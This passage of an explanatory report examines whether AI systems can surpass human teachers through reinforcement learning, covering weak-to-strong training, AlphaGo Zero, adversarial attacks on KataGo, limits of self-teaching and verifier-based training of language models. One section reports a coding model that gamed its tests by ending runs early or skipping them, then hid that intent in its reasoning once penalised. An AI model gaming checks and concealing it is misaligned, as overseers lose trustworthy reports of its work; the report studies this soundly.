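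The poor result on predicting people's preferences matters most for RLHF, which depends on a reward model to make such predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale badly to models beyond human level without better methods. They also warned that their experiment might make the problem look too easy, because the student models' pre-training data included plenty of human-level work, and knowledge beyond human level might be harder to draw out of a model.

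### Newer attempts to get past the teacher

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) describes a way to train a model without external labels. The method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can easily predict from the rest of the set. The model then trains on those labels. In one test, it had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time and the model about 80%, the same accuracy it reached when trained on correct labels. Since an author's gender is a fact rather than the raters' opinion, this is a clear case of a model outperforming the people who might have labelled its data.

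Their method also beat training on human labels at predicting which chatbot answers are more helpful and harmless. This is weaker evidence of judgement beyond human level. Each training label came from one person, while the correct test answers were the majority view of four people, so the model may have done better only by avoiding individual raters' inconsistencies.

The method did no better than chance when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing the model knew about good poetry pointed to that preference. Human labels are therefore still necessary when people want something the model could not have guessed.

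A model's earlier training also affects whether it can learn from unreliable rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with few examples, wrong rewards or rewards they generated themselves. Some learned skills that carried over to new problems, while others quickly reached high rewards by memorising. In the models that generalised, the reasoning steps had already supported the answers before reinforcement learning began. A small Llama model that had failed in all three settings succeeded after more pre-training on relevant text and training on worked examples of reasoning.

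The largest recent gain came from AI systems that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on people's preferences between chatbot answers. The Claude agents recovered 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But one of the agents' methods produced no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system.

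The agents also had feedback that human supervisors of a more capable model would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, a score that can only be calculated with correct labels. Those labels therefore guided the search for a training method, even though the final student learned from a weak teacher.

Researchers can also try to improve weak judgements instead of getting more from them. In *critique*, a model points out possible errors in an output, so the rater can check a particular step instead of searching the whole proof. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and the rater decides which made the better case. Both methods assume that raters recognise errors more easily when a model points them out. One of the earlier methods Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned was a version of critique, in which they used reinforcement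 learning to train the strong model to write critiques for the weak teacher. It recovered at most 0.23 of the gap on people's preferences. This is only weak evidence against critique, because the teacher was a language model with half a billion weights and may have been much worse than a person at telling good criticisms from bad ones.

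## How trial and error gets past human play in games

The rules of a board game determine who won, so a program that learns from results doesn't need anyone to recognise a good move. By playing a few hundred games with each of two moves, it can learn which one wins more often, even if chess masters prefer the other.

### A choice between two actions

Suppose action A earns a reward of 0.5 and action B earns 0.8. The demonstrators choose A 90% of the time and B 10%.

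| Learner | Choices after training | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | A 90%, B 10% | 0.53 |
| Copy of the commonest choice | Always A | 0.50 |
| Learner that sees the rewards | Almost always B | Almost 0.80 |

Always copying the most common choice gives the worst result, because the demonstrators mostly make the same mistake. Neither copy receives the rewards that would reveal that mistake.

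The learner that sees the rewards can start as a faithful copy, earning 0.53 on average. B's reward is 0.27 above that average and A's is 0.03 below it, so training makes B more probable. By the time the learner chooses each action half the time, its average has risen to 0.65, but B's reward is still above the average and A's is still below it. Training therefore continues to make B more probable until the learner hardly ever chooses A.

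The demonstrators help this learner a little. Because they sometimes chose B, it will probably try B early on, and there is only a 12% chance that it won't in its first 20 attempts. If they had never chosen B, a faithful copy would never try it either, and would keep earning 0.5 until its trainers made it experiment.

### Why repeated improvement has no human stopping point

In a game, the reward arrives only at the end, after many moves. The *policy improvement theorem* extends the two-action example to such tasks. Write V(s) for the total reward that a policy can expect from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) for what it can expect if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual. Now make a new policy that, in every situation s, takes an action for which

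Q(s, a) ≥ V(s).

By the theorem, the new policy does at least as well as the old one from every situation.

Suppose a chess player wins half her games from a certain position, but would win 55% if she changed her next move there and then played as before. If she finds such changes in many positions, she can adopt them all at once without lowering her expected result from any position. To see why, suppose she applies the changes only to her first move, then to her first two, and so on to the end of the game. Each step changes a move only where the new one does better when followed by her old play, so it can't lower her expected result.

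A learner can then evaluate the new policy and improve it again, a procedure called *policy iteration*. If the task has a finite number of situations and actions, the improvements stop only when no policy could do better. This result doesn't depend on the demonstrators' ability, so their ability doesn't limit how good the learner can become.

But the guarantee depends on knowing Q and V accurately in every situation. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a program can only estimate these values. This form of the theorem also assumes that everything outside the policy stays the same, including the opponent. In self-play, the opponent changes whenever the learner does, and a new version that beats the old one could still lose to a different opponent.

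### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

AlphaGo Zero used an approximate form of policy iteration. Its neural network took in the stones on the board and the recent moves. It produced a probability, p, for every legal move and a forecast, v, of the game's result for the player about to move, ranging from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The network began with random weights, so its first moves and forecasts were worthless. It could learn because a procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search* usually found better moves than the network proposed. Before every move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each one started from the current position and followed a line of possible moves until it reached a position the search had not yet examined. The network forecast the result from there, and the program updated the average forecast for each move along the line.

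At each step of a simulation, the program followed the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average forecast after that move, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. The search tries moves with a high P early, but as a move's N grows, its U shrinks and Q matters more.

Suppose the network gives an obvious move a probability of 90% and a surprising sacrifice 10%. Most of the early simulations follow the obvious move. If the positions after the sacrifice keep turning out better, later simulations switch to it, and it might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations. The search then gives each move a probability in proportion to the number of simulations that tried it, so the sacrifice rises from 10% to 75%.

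During training games, the program also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tried moves the network had ruled out. When a game ended, it scored the board and saved three things for every position: the position itself, the search's probabilities π, and the result z, which was +1 if the player to move had gone on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

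loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises bad forecasts. When the network forecasts 0.6 for a player, the term is 0.16 if that player wins and 2.56 if the player loses. This ties the forecasts to real results. Without it, the search would only recombine the network's own estimates.

The second term is the cross-entropy that imitation learning minimises, with the search in place of human demonstrators. In the example, the network gave the sacrifice 10% while the search gave it 75%, which makes the term 1.75. If the network also gave it 75%, the term would fall to 0.56, its lowest possible value. The last term is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

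AlphaGo Zero also learned by imitation, but it imitated its own search, which kept improving. Once the network had learned the moves the search chose, the next search started from a better network and usually found even better moves. After every 1,000 training steps, the program tested the new network in 400 games against the best one so far. If the new network won more than 55% of them, the program switched to using it to generate training games.

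Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that the method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" because the program learns from the strongest player in the world, which is itself.

### What the results say about human data

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

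Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong players in games from KGS, an online Go server. A player built on this network was at first much stronger than AlphaGo Zero, which began by playing at random. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the results of their games. Even so, AlphaGo Zero defeated the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training.

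This is the paper's fairest test of imitation against self-play, because both networks had the same design. It shows that a network can win more often despite being worse at predicting experts' moves. But the human-trained network had no self-play training, so the test doesn't show whether learning from human games first would help or hinder a program that then learns by self-play.

The better-known results are harder to interpret. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Lee had first learned from human games, but it also had an older network design. Silver and colleagues tested the designs separately by training each on the same set of self-play games. Two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. By the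 usual formula, a 1,200-point lead means winning 99.9% of games, so the better network alone could account for a score close to 100–0.

A second run used a larger network and 29 million games over 40 days. The table gives the ratings when each full program had five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating | First trained on human games? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 | No |
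| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | No |

AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, with two hours per player in each game. Master had the same network design, learning method and kind of search, but started from human games. It also used handcrafted features, which are facts about the position that engineers thought useful, and *rollouts*, which are fast games that a simpler policy plays to the end to see who wins. Any of these differences could have made Master weaker, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of human data.

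Master matters at least as much to the ceiling argument as the program that beat it. In January 2017, it won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals. It had first learned from human games, but it went far beyond them because it then learned from its own results. This is consistent with Silver and Sutton's claim, which is about imitation alone, but it is evidence against the idea that human data permanently limit a system that later practises.

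Without search, AlphaGo Zero's trained network played the move it rated most probable. Its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015. Adding search during play raised the rating by more than 2,000 points. The network had trained on millions of the search's decisions but could not match that strength on its own. It supplied good candidate moves and forecasts, and much of the program's strength came from using them to look ahead.

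A smaller search can be enough. Without search, KataGo, a later self-taught program, plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe, and researchers estimate that it passes the best humans with only 64 simulations per move. In both programs, though, computation after training improves play.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later played its own new variations more often than the standard ones. But it learned in a different order from people. One of the first things human beginners learn is the *ladder*, a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, sometimes across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned to play ladders correctly only late in training, when it already played well in other ways.

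### Backgammon, chess and StarCraft

A backgammon program had provided a cleaner comparison more than 20 years earlier. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that started from random weights and learned by playing both sides of the game. It estimated the expected result of each position and chose the move that led to the best estimate. After each move, training shifted its estimate for the previous position toward its estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, training shifted its last estimate toward the actual result. Early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in ordinary play.

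Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, had learned from expert games. It won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, but played only at a strong intermediate level. With only the positions of the pieces as input, TD-Gammon reached about the same level after 200,000 games. Neurogammon, however, had also received handcrafted features that encoded experts' ideas about the game. When Tesauro gave TD-Gammon the same features, it became far stronger than Neurogammon.

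With the features equal, learning from results beat learning from experts' choices. But human knowledge still mattered, because without the features, self-play only drew level with imitation. (Later versions of TD-Gammon also trained for longer and looked further ahead, so not all of their lead came from the source of the training data.)

TD-Gammon came close to the best human players without clearly passing them. In 1991, it lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players. A later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Yet in some positions its judgement was better than anyone's. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a piece to a spot where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon chose a different move, which almost completely replaced the old one after a few top players tried it in tournaments.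 Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's highest-rated players, said the program's judgement was far better than his own, although his technique was still better in positions that called for exact calculation.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) showed that AlphaGo Zero's method also worked in chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, used almost the same settings for all three games, including Go. In each game, it started training from random play and then played 100 games against a leading program.

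| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. It learned without any human games, yet found all 12 of the openings that people play most often, which is some evidence that people had already found many good moves over centuries of play.

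Chess programs had surpassed people before AlphaZero taught itself the game, so the chess result does not show that self-teaching is necessary. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997, and Stockfish was already far stronger than any human. Both combined a very fast search with rules for judging positions that people had written and tuned. In its games against AlphaZero, Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined about 80,000. Human ideas about chess could therefore support play beyond human level, as long as a machine used them to look much further ahead than people can. AlphaZero added a better way of judging positions, which it had learned from its own games.

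The method carried over between games better than the skill did. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. MuZero, a successor described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), extended the approach to video games. It learned a model that predicted what it needed for planning, instead of using the game's rules to work out what would follow each move. It still had to practise in a working copy of each game.

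For the video game StarCraft II, DeepMind's program AlphaStar instead started by imitating recorded human games. It then improved by reinforcement learning against a *league*, a varied group of other versions of the program. In 2019, it reached grandmaster level, the top rank for players on the game's public servers. One reason for starting with human games is that StarCraft players have to manage an economy and an army at once, and random orders almost never achieve anything useful. Like AlphaGo Master, AlphaStar combined imitation with trial and error, so its success can't be credited to either method alone.

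### How people can still beat the best Go programs

Tesauro warned in 1995 that self-play might fail in games without dice. The dice in backgammon force a program into many different positions. In a game such as Go, he wrote, a program might explore only a small part of the possible positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well enough against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found something similar in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program much as KataGo was trained, except that it always played against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker had access to the moves KataGo would consider in any position, but not to its weights. It learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than play like it.

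The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while the game's result was still undecided, then trained a second attacker.

The second attacker found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. With 4,096 simulations per move, more than enough to beat the best humans, KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games. Even with 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

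Although the attacker beats KataGo, it plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo beats the best professionals, who would beat those amateurs. A Go program that can beat stronger players therefore doesn't always beat weaker ones.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the trick without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked version of KataGo on the Go server KGS. He also won after giving it a handicap of nine stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

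People could learn the trick easily, but there is no record of anyone finding it before the attacking program did, even though players had been practising with KataGo since 2019. Trial and error exposed a weakness that self-play had not revealed, because the learner faced a different kind of opponent. A person then learned the trick by studying demonstrations from a program that was worse than him at Go.

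### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The new KataGo almost always beat the old attacker. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the new version running 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair, along with two other repairs, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained new attackers against each repaired program.

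| Repair | Games that fresh attackers won |
|---|---|
| More training from positions where the ring attack is under way | 56% against KataGo's May 2024 version, with 65,536 simulations per move |
| Nine rounds in which the attacker and KataGo took turns to train against each other | 81% with 512 simulations per move, but only 4% with 4,096 |
| A different type of network, a transformer | 78% with 65,536 simulations per move |

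The middle repair was less effective than it looks, because the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Attacks also needed little computing power compared with training the programs they beat. The attacker that won 81% of games used less than 5% as much as its opponent's training. Another attacker found a new trick where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move.

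Most of the attacks varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People could defend against one version as easily as another. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had practised on, but did not seem to learn the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group.

Transformers had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues ruled out KataGo's usual type of network as the cause. They suspect self-play training, in which the program faces only an opponent with the same strength and way of choosing moves. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither learns to defend one. However, they reached this explanation mainly by elimination, and they acknowledge that the cause could be a more general weakness of neural networks.

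Both groups suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did in its league. This might work better than ordinary self-play, but it takes more computation, and neither group tested it on Go. A repair may still be possible despite the repeated failures, because defending against a known attack took little computation. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but that finding enough different attacks would take most of the computation.

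### Superhuman against whom

KataGo's ordinary play is better than any person's. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. He chose the handicap because, he said, "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game and won the other two.

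According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought a human might need a head start of six stones against KataGo. Shin said he still wasn't confident of beating it consistently with two. So the best human player needed a head start, whereas the Go expert using the ring attack could give KataGo nine stones and win. The two results come from different versions and settings of KataGo, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

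"Superhuman" can mean that a program does better than the best people against opponents who play in the usual way, or that no person can beat it reliably. KataGo is superhuman only in the first sense. Human champions also lose, but they don't lose most of their games to a trick that an amateur could learn to avoid.

Self-play has made KataGo much stronger than the best human players in ordinary games, despite its weakness in judging large rings of stones. But that weakness undermines the premise that a self-taught learner's data improve as the learner does. KataGo's training games got better in the kinds of position it tended to reach, while its judgement of large rings remained worse than a novice's.

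Human players have also improved since AlphaGo. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on Shin's match, said that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. Shin plays so much like a program that his nickname is "Shin-telligence". Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game he played more than 50 moves without a mistake in one of the long opening sequences that Go programs have introduced.

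## What limits a system that teaches itself

Self-play took Go programs past the best human players, and David Silver expects learning from experience to go much further. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* gives his aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Silver and Sutton write that AlphaZero showed "potentially unlimited scalability" as its network, experience and thinking time grew. On the boldest reading, a self-taught system could keep learning without limit.

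A system can keep learning forever without improving without limit, though. A doctor has to learn about new strains of flu every winter, yet she may be no better at treating flu at 60 than she was at 40. A program that teaches itself noughts and crosses soon plays perfectly and then has nothing left to learn.

### Perfect play and pure chance

No player can do better than perfect play. Most adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so there is no room above human level. In checkers there is a little room. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Computers calculated the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, starting with one piece and working up, for a total of 39 trillion positions. They then searched forward from the opening until every line of play that mattered reached a position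 with a known result.

The checkers proof supplies a strategy that never loses. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, so even a perfect opponent would probably have drawn with him nearly every time. Schaeffer's program Chinook lost its 1992 match against Tinsley by two wins to four, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007). In a 1994 rematch, they drew all six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. Top players drew so often that championships since 1934 have chosen the first three moves at random from a list.

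These results understate how much people still had to learn about checkers. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a position that masters had considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second. A perfect program could therefore know far more about the game than Tinsley did and still score only slightly better against him. (Chinook did not teach itself, but perfect play limits every kind of player.)

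Go leaves a self-taught system room to improve beyond human play. The world's top-ranked player needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo, and nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play.

A self-taught player also gets closer to perfection at a rising cost. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs by AlphaZero's method to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two thirds of the games. Jones suggests that each program may in effect have a pool of strategies as large as its computation allows, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins. If program A has computation C_A and program B has C_B, that gives

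probability that A wins = C_A / (C_A + C_B).

With eight times the computation, A would win eight games in nine. On the Elo scale, every doubling adds about 120 points, so a gain of 1,200 points takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much computation. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. In each of these games, the steady gains have to level off at perfect play.

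In other tasks, chance sets the limit. Suppose everything anyone can measure today implies a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A forecaster who says 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits on days like this, and one who says 60% has a loss of 0.91. The second forecaster can improve by at most 0.03 bits, however long she practises. Better instruments might change the odds by providing new information, but they wouldn't make her more skilled.

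### Finding a first reward

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more probable, so it can't begin until the learner has received a reward. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with 10 choices of which only one is right, and the learner is rewarded only if it gets all 20 right. The table shows the average time to a first success at a million attempts per second.

| Probability of the right choice at each step | Attempts per success | Time |
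|---|---|---|
| 10% (random choice) | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |
| 20% | About 10¹⁴ | 3 years |
| 50% | About 1 million | 1 second |
| 90% | About 8 | Almost none |

An imitator that makes the right choice half the time is nearly useless on its own, because it completes the whole task only once in a million attempts. But it is a far better starting point for trial and error than nothing. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that strong priors from human data reduced the reliance on exploration.

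The same head start can make the learner less likely to find unusual solutions. Suppose people choose correctly half the time at 19 of the 20 steps, but only once in 1,000 times at the remaining step. A learner that starts by copying them will succeed about once in 500 million attempts. That is still far better than random choice over the whole task, but at the step where people usually go wrong, the learner is a hundred times less likely to choose correctly than one choosing at random. For this reason, Silver and Sutton want new methods of exploration to find behaviours "radically different from human priors".

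A learner without human data can find its first reward through a *curriculum*, a series of tasks that starts easy and gets harder. If the trainers start the learner one step from the end, it will succeed about once in 10 attempts. After it has learned that step, they can start it two steps from the end, then three. Each stage takes about 10 attempts, so a 20-step task takes about 200 attempts instead of 10²⁰. This works only if the trainers can set up a situation near the end, which they can easily do with a chess endgame but not with a proof that nobody has found.

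Self-play provides a curriculum automatically. When two beginners play Go, one of them wins, so the learner gets useful rewards from the start, and its opponent improves along with it. This explains how AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves. Self-play doesn't help much with a task that has no opponent, such as writing a program that works. Even with an opponent, random play may achieve too little to learn from, as in StarCraft.

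A third way is to reward the learner for curiosity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried this in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring. They gave the learner an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained one network to predict the outputs of another whose weights were random and fixed. The first network's predictions were good for screens it had seen often and poor for new ones. The learner outscored the average human player without demonstrations, and occasionally finished the first level.

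Curiosity works well there because a new room in the game usually brings the player closer to something valuable. In the 20-step task it would be much less useful, since nearly all the wrong paths would be new too.

If a learner would need 3 million years to find a reward, the difficulty of finding it is a limit in practice. It isn't an absolute limit, because even random choice would succeed eventually.

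### Rewards without the intended result

Once a system has found a reward, it learns whatever earns more of it. In Go, the designers wanted the program to win and could reward exactly that. In most other tasks, designers have to reward something measurable that usually accompanies the result they want.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained on programming tasks, rewarding it when its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to collect the reward without solving the problem, by ending a run early or skipping tests in ways that the scoring software counted as a pass. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept using the tricks.

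The reward in this case was grounded because it came from running the code. A grounded reward avoids a rater's mistakes, but it can still reflect mistakes by the person who decides which consequences to measure.

Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as a reward for a system that teaches Spanish. Among ordinary students, those who do better in the exam usually speak better too. But a tutor that optimised exam results very strongly might drill its student on past questions until she could score 95% but still couldn't order lunch in Spanish. The reward has to match the goal even for the highest-scoring behaviours, which the designers are least likely to have seen before. If it doesn't, further training can raise the reward while the student learns no more Spanish, and more computation doesn't remove this limit.

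Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct the reward as they go. If a system told to maximise paperclip production began to alarm people, their concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another after seeing someone game the system, and they concede that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. Each correction depends on someone noticing the problem. Baker and colleagues could notice because they knew what working code should do. Where nobody can tell real success from apparent success, human judgement limits the system again, as it does when people's ratings are the reward.

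### Skill learned in a simulator

Trial and error takes so many attempts that researchers usually train robots in a *simulator*, a program that calculates what would happen after each action. AlphaGo Zero's simulator had no errors because the rules of Go fully determine the result of each move, but a simulator of the physical world always has some.

The possible damage depends on the length of the task. Suppose each of T steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, and at each step there is a probability ε that the simulator's next situation differs from the real one. The chance that simulation and reality have parted ways by step t is then at most εt. Adding this up over all the steps gives

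difference between a policy's simulated and real reward ≤ about εT²/2.

The policy that does best in the simulator can therefore fall short of the best real policy by up to εT², since the simulator may overrate its own top policy and underrate the real best one. If ε is 0.1% and the task has 100 steps, the shortfall could be 10 out of a possible 100. The worst-case bound on an imitator's errors also grows with the square of the task's length. Practising longer in the simulator doesn't reduce ε, and may lead the learner to policies that score well only because of the simulator's errors.

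Nevertheless, policies trained in simulators have beaten human champions in the real world. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a small racing drone called Swift to fly through a course of seven gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. They flew the real drone and measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions. They then added these errors to the simulator and continued training there. Swift raced three human champions, who had been given a week to practise on the course. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

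Swift's defeats show what its simulator left out. Swift had learned to fly the course without an opponent, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent's drone. It also hadn't learned to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often kept flying if their drone still worked.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology, also trained by reinforcement learning, beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League at a competition in Abu Dhabi. Its developers had less control over the conditions than Kaufmann's group, because the organisers supplied the drone and built the course.

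Errors in a simulator therefore don't always keep a system below human level. But people had found and repaired the errors that mattered for Swift, whose task lasts less than a minute and has an obvious measure of success.

### A world larger than the learner

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, doubt that this kind of repair can work in general because they think the world is far more complex than any agent in it, an idea called the *big world hypothesis*. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton argues that this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. He says nobody can write a program that correctly simulates what an investor across the table is thinking or how friction will wear down a particular robot's motors.

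An interviewer objected that newer self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulators and then adapted the result to real roads, apparently with success. Javed asked how many engineers that had taken. He said they must have built a simulator, found that the cars behaved differently on real roads, and fixed the simulator several times. He would instead let the agent learn its own model of the world, without the engineers, and correct that model whenever a prediction failed.

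It is unclear how close researchers are to this. Sutton said the field had no examples of a system learning a model and then planning with it. MuZero looks like a clear counterexample, since it plans with a model it learned. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, such as the private concepts that elite athletes develop for particular movements.

The hypothesis also suggests that self-teaching has limits. If the world is too complex for any agent to represent fully, a self-taught agent has to rely on approximations too. Sutton says that these approximations will be severe, and that an agent with limited capacity has to keep learning so that they fit the part of the world it is in.

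Two papers try to make the idea precise. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in a good test environment, increasing an agent's capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. Hex fails the first condition because a large enough network could play it perfectly and gain nothing from growing further. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as a program running inside a larger computer that also runs its world, so researchers don't have to set a limit on the agent's capacity, as they usually do. The paper proves that such an agent is always constrained, because its position is equivalent to facing a world with infinitely many states that it can only partly observe.

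An agent that never stops learning also needs a way to keep what it has learned. Javed says that if a neural network updates all its weights after a single new example, it damages much of its earlier knowledge, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Companies avoid this by collecting examples from many users and updating on all of them together, but a single agent has only its own stream of experience.

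Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights hardly change after a new example. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety in a network's initial random weights. Sutton and Javed have not yet demonstrated this cure. They expect to spend the next couple of years combining these methods, and Javed thinks a large model would have to learn from scratch with them.

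### When each trial takes months

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. In medicine, an attempt can mean treating patients and waiting to see whether they recover. If each attempt used 200 patients, 4.9 million attempts would require nearly a billion patients. If each attempt took eight weeks and 1,000 ran at once, they would take about 750 years.

Good experimental design can reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but only so far. Suppose one treatment helps 50% of patients and another helps 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,600 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A Go program can play that many games in minutes without hurting anyone, while the trial gives half its patients the worse treatment.

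Silver and Sutton accept that learning from physical experience takes time. They write that a new drug, even one designed with AI's help, needs trials that can't be completed overnight. They suggest that such delays may slow AI's improvement of itself, which they count as a possible safety benefit. The same delays would also slow the medical discoveries that they expect such systems to make.

A system could avoid some of the delay by practising on simulated patients, but it would then depend on how accurately the simulator represents the human body. It could also learn from medical records, which show what happened to millions of real patients, without putting anyone at further risk. These outcomes could correct doctors' mistaken beliefs, as the survival times did in Einhorn's study. But the records are human data, and they cover only the treatments that doctors chose to give.

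A system that teaches itself is limited by the task, the reward and the supply of experience rather than by the skill of human demonstrators, so it can end up better or worse than people. A system that taught itself medicine without existing medical records would probably run out of time and volunteers long before it became as good as a doctor. In Go, self-taught programs became much better than any human player, because games take almost no resources to play and the score measures exactly what the designers wanted.

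## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their human training data

As in Go, a computer can check results in programming and school mathematics in a fraction of a second, by running a program on a set of tests or comparing a numerical answer with the right one. Developers of language models therefore often train them by trial and error on such problems after pre-training on human text.

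Some researchers think reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve problems that it couldn't solve before, while others think it only makes the model more reliable at what it had already learned from human text.

### Training with a verifier

A *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. During training, the model attempts a problem several times, producing some reasoning and a final answer each time. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the words of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed attempts less probable.

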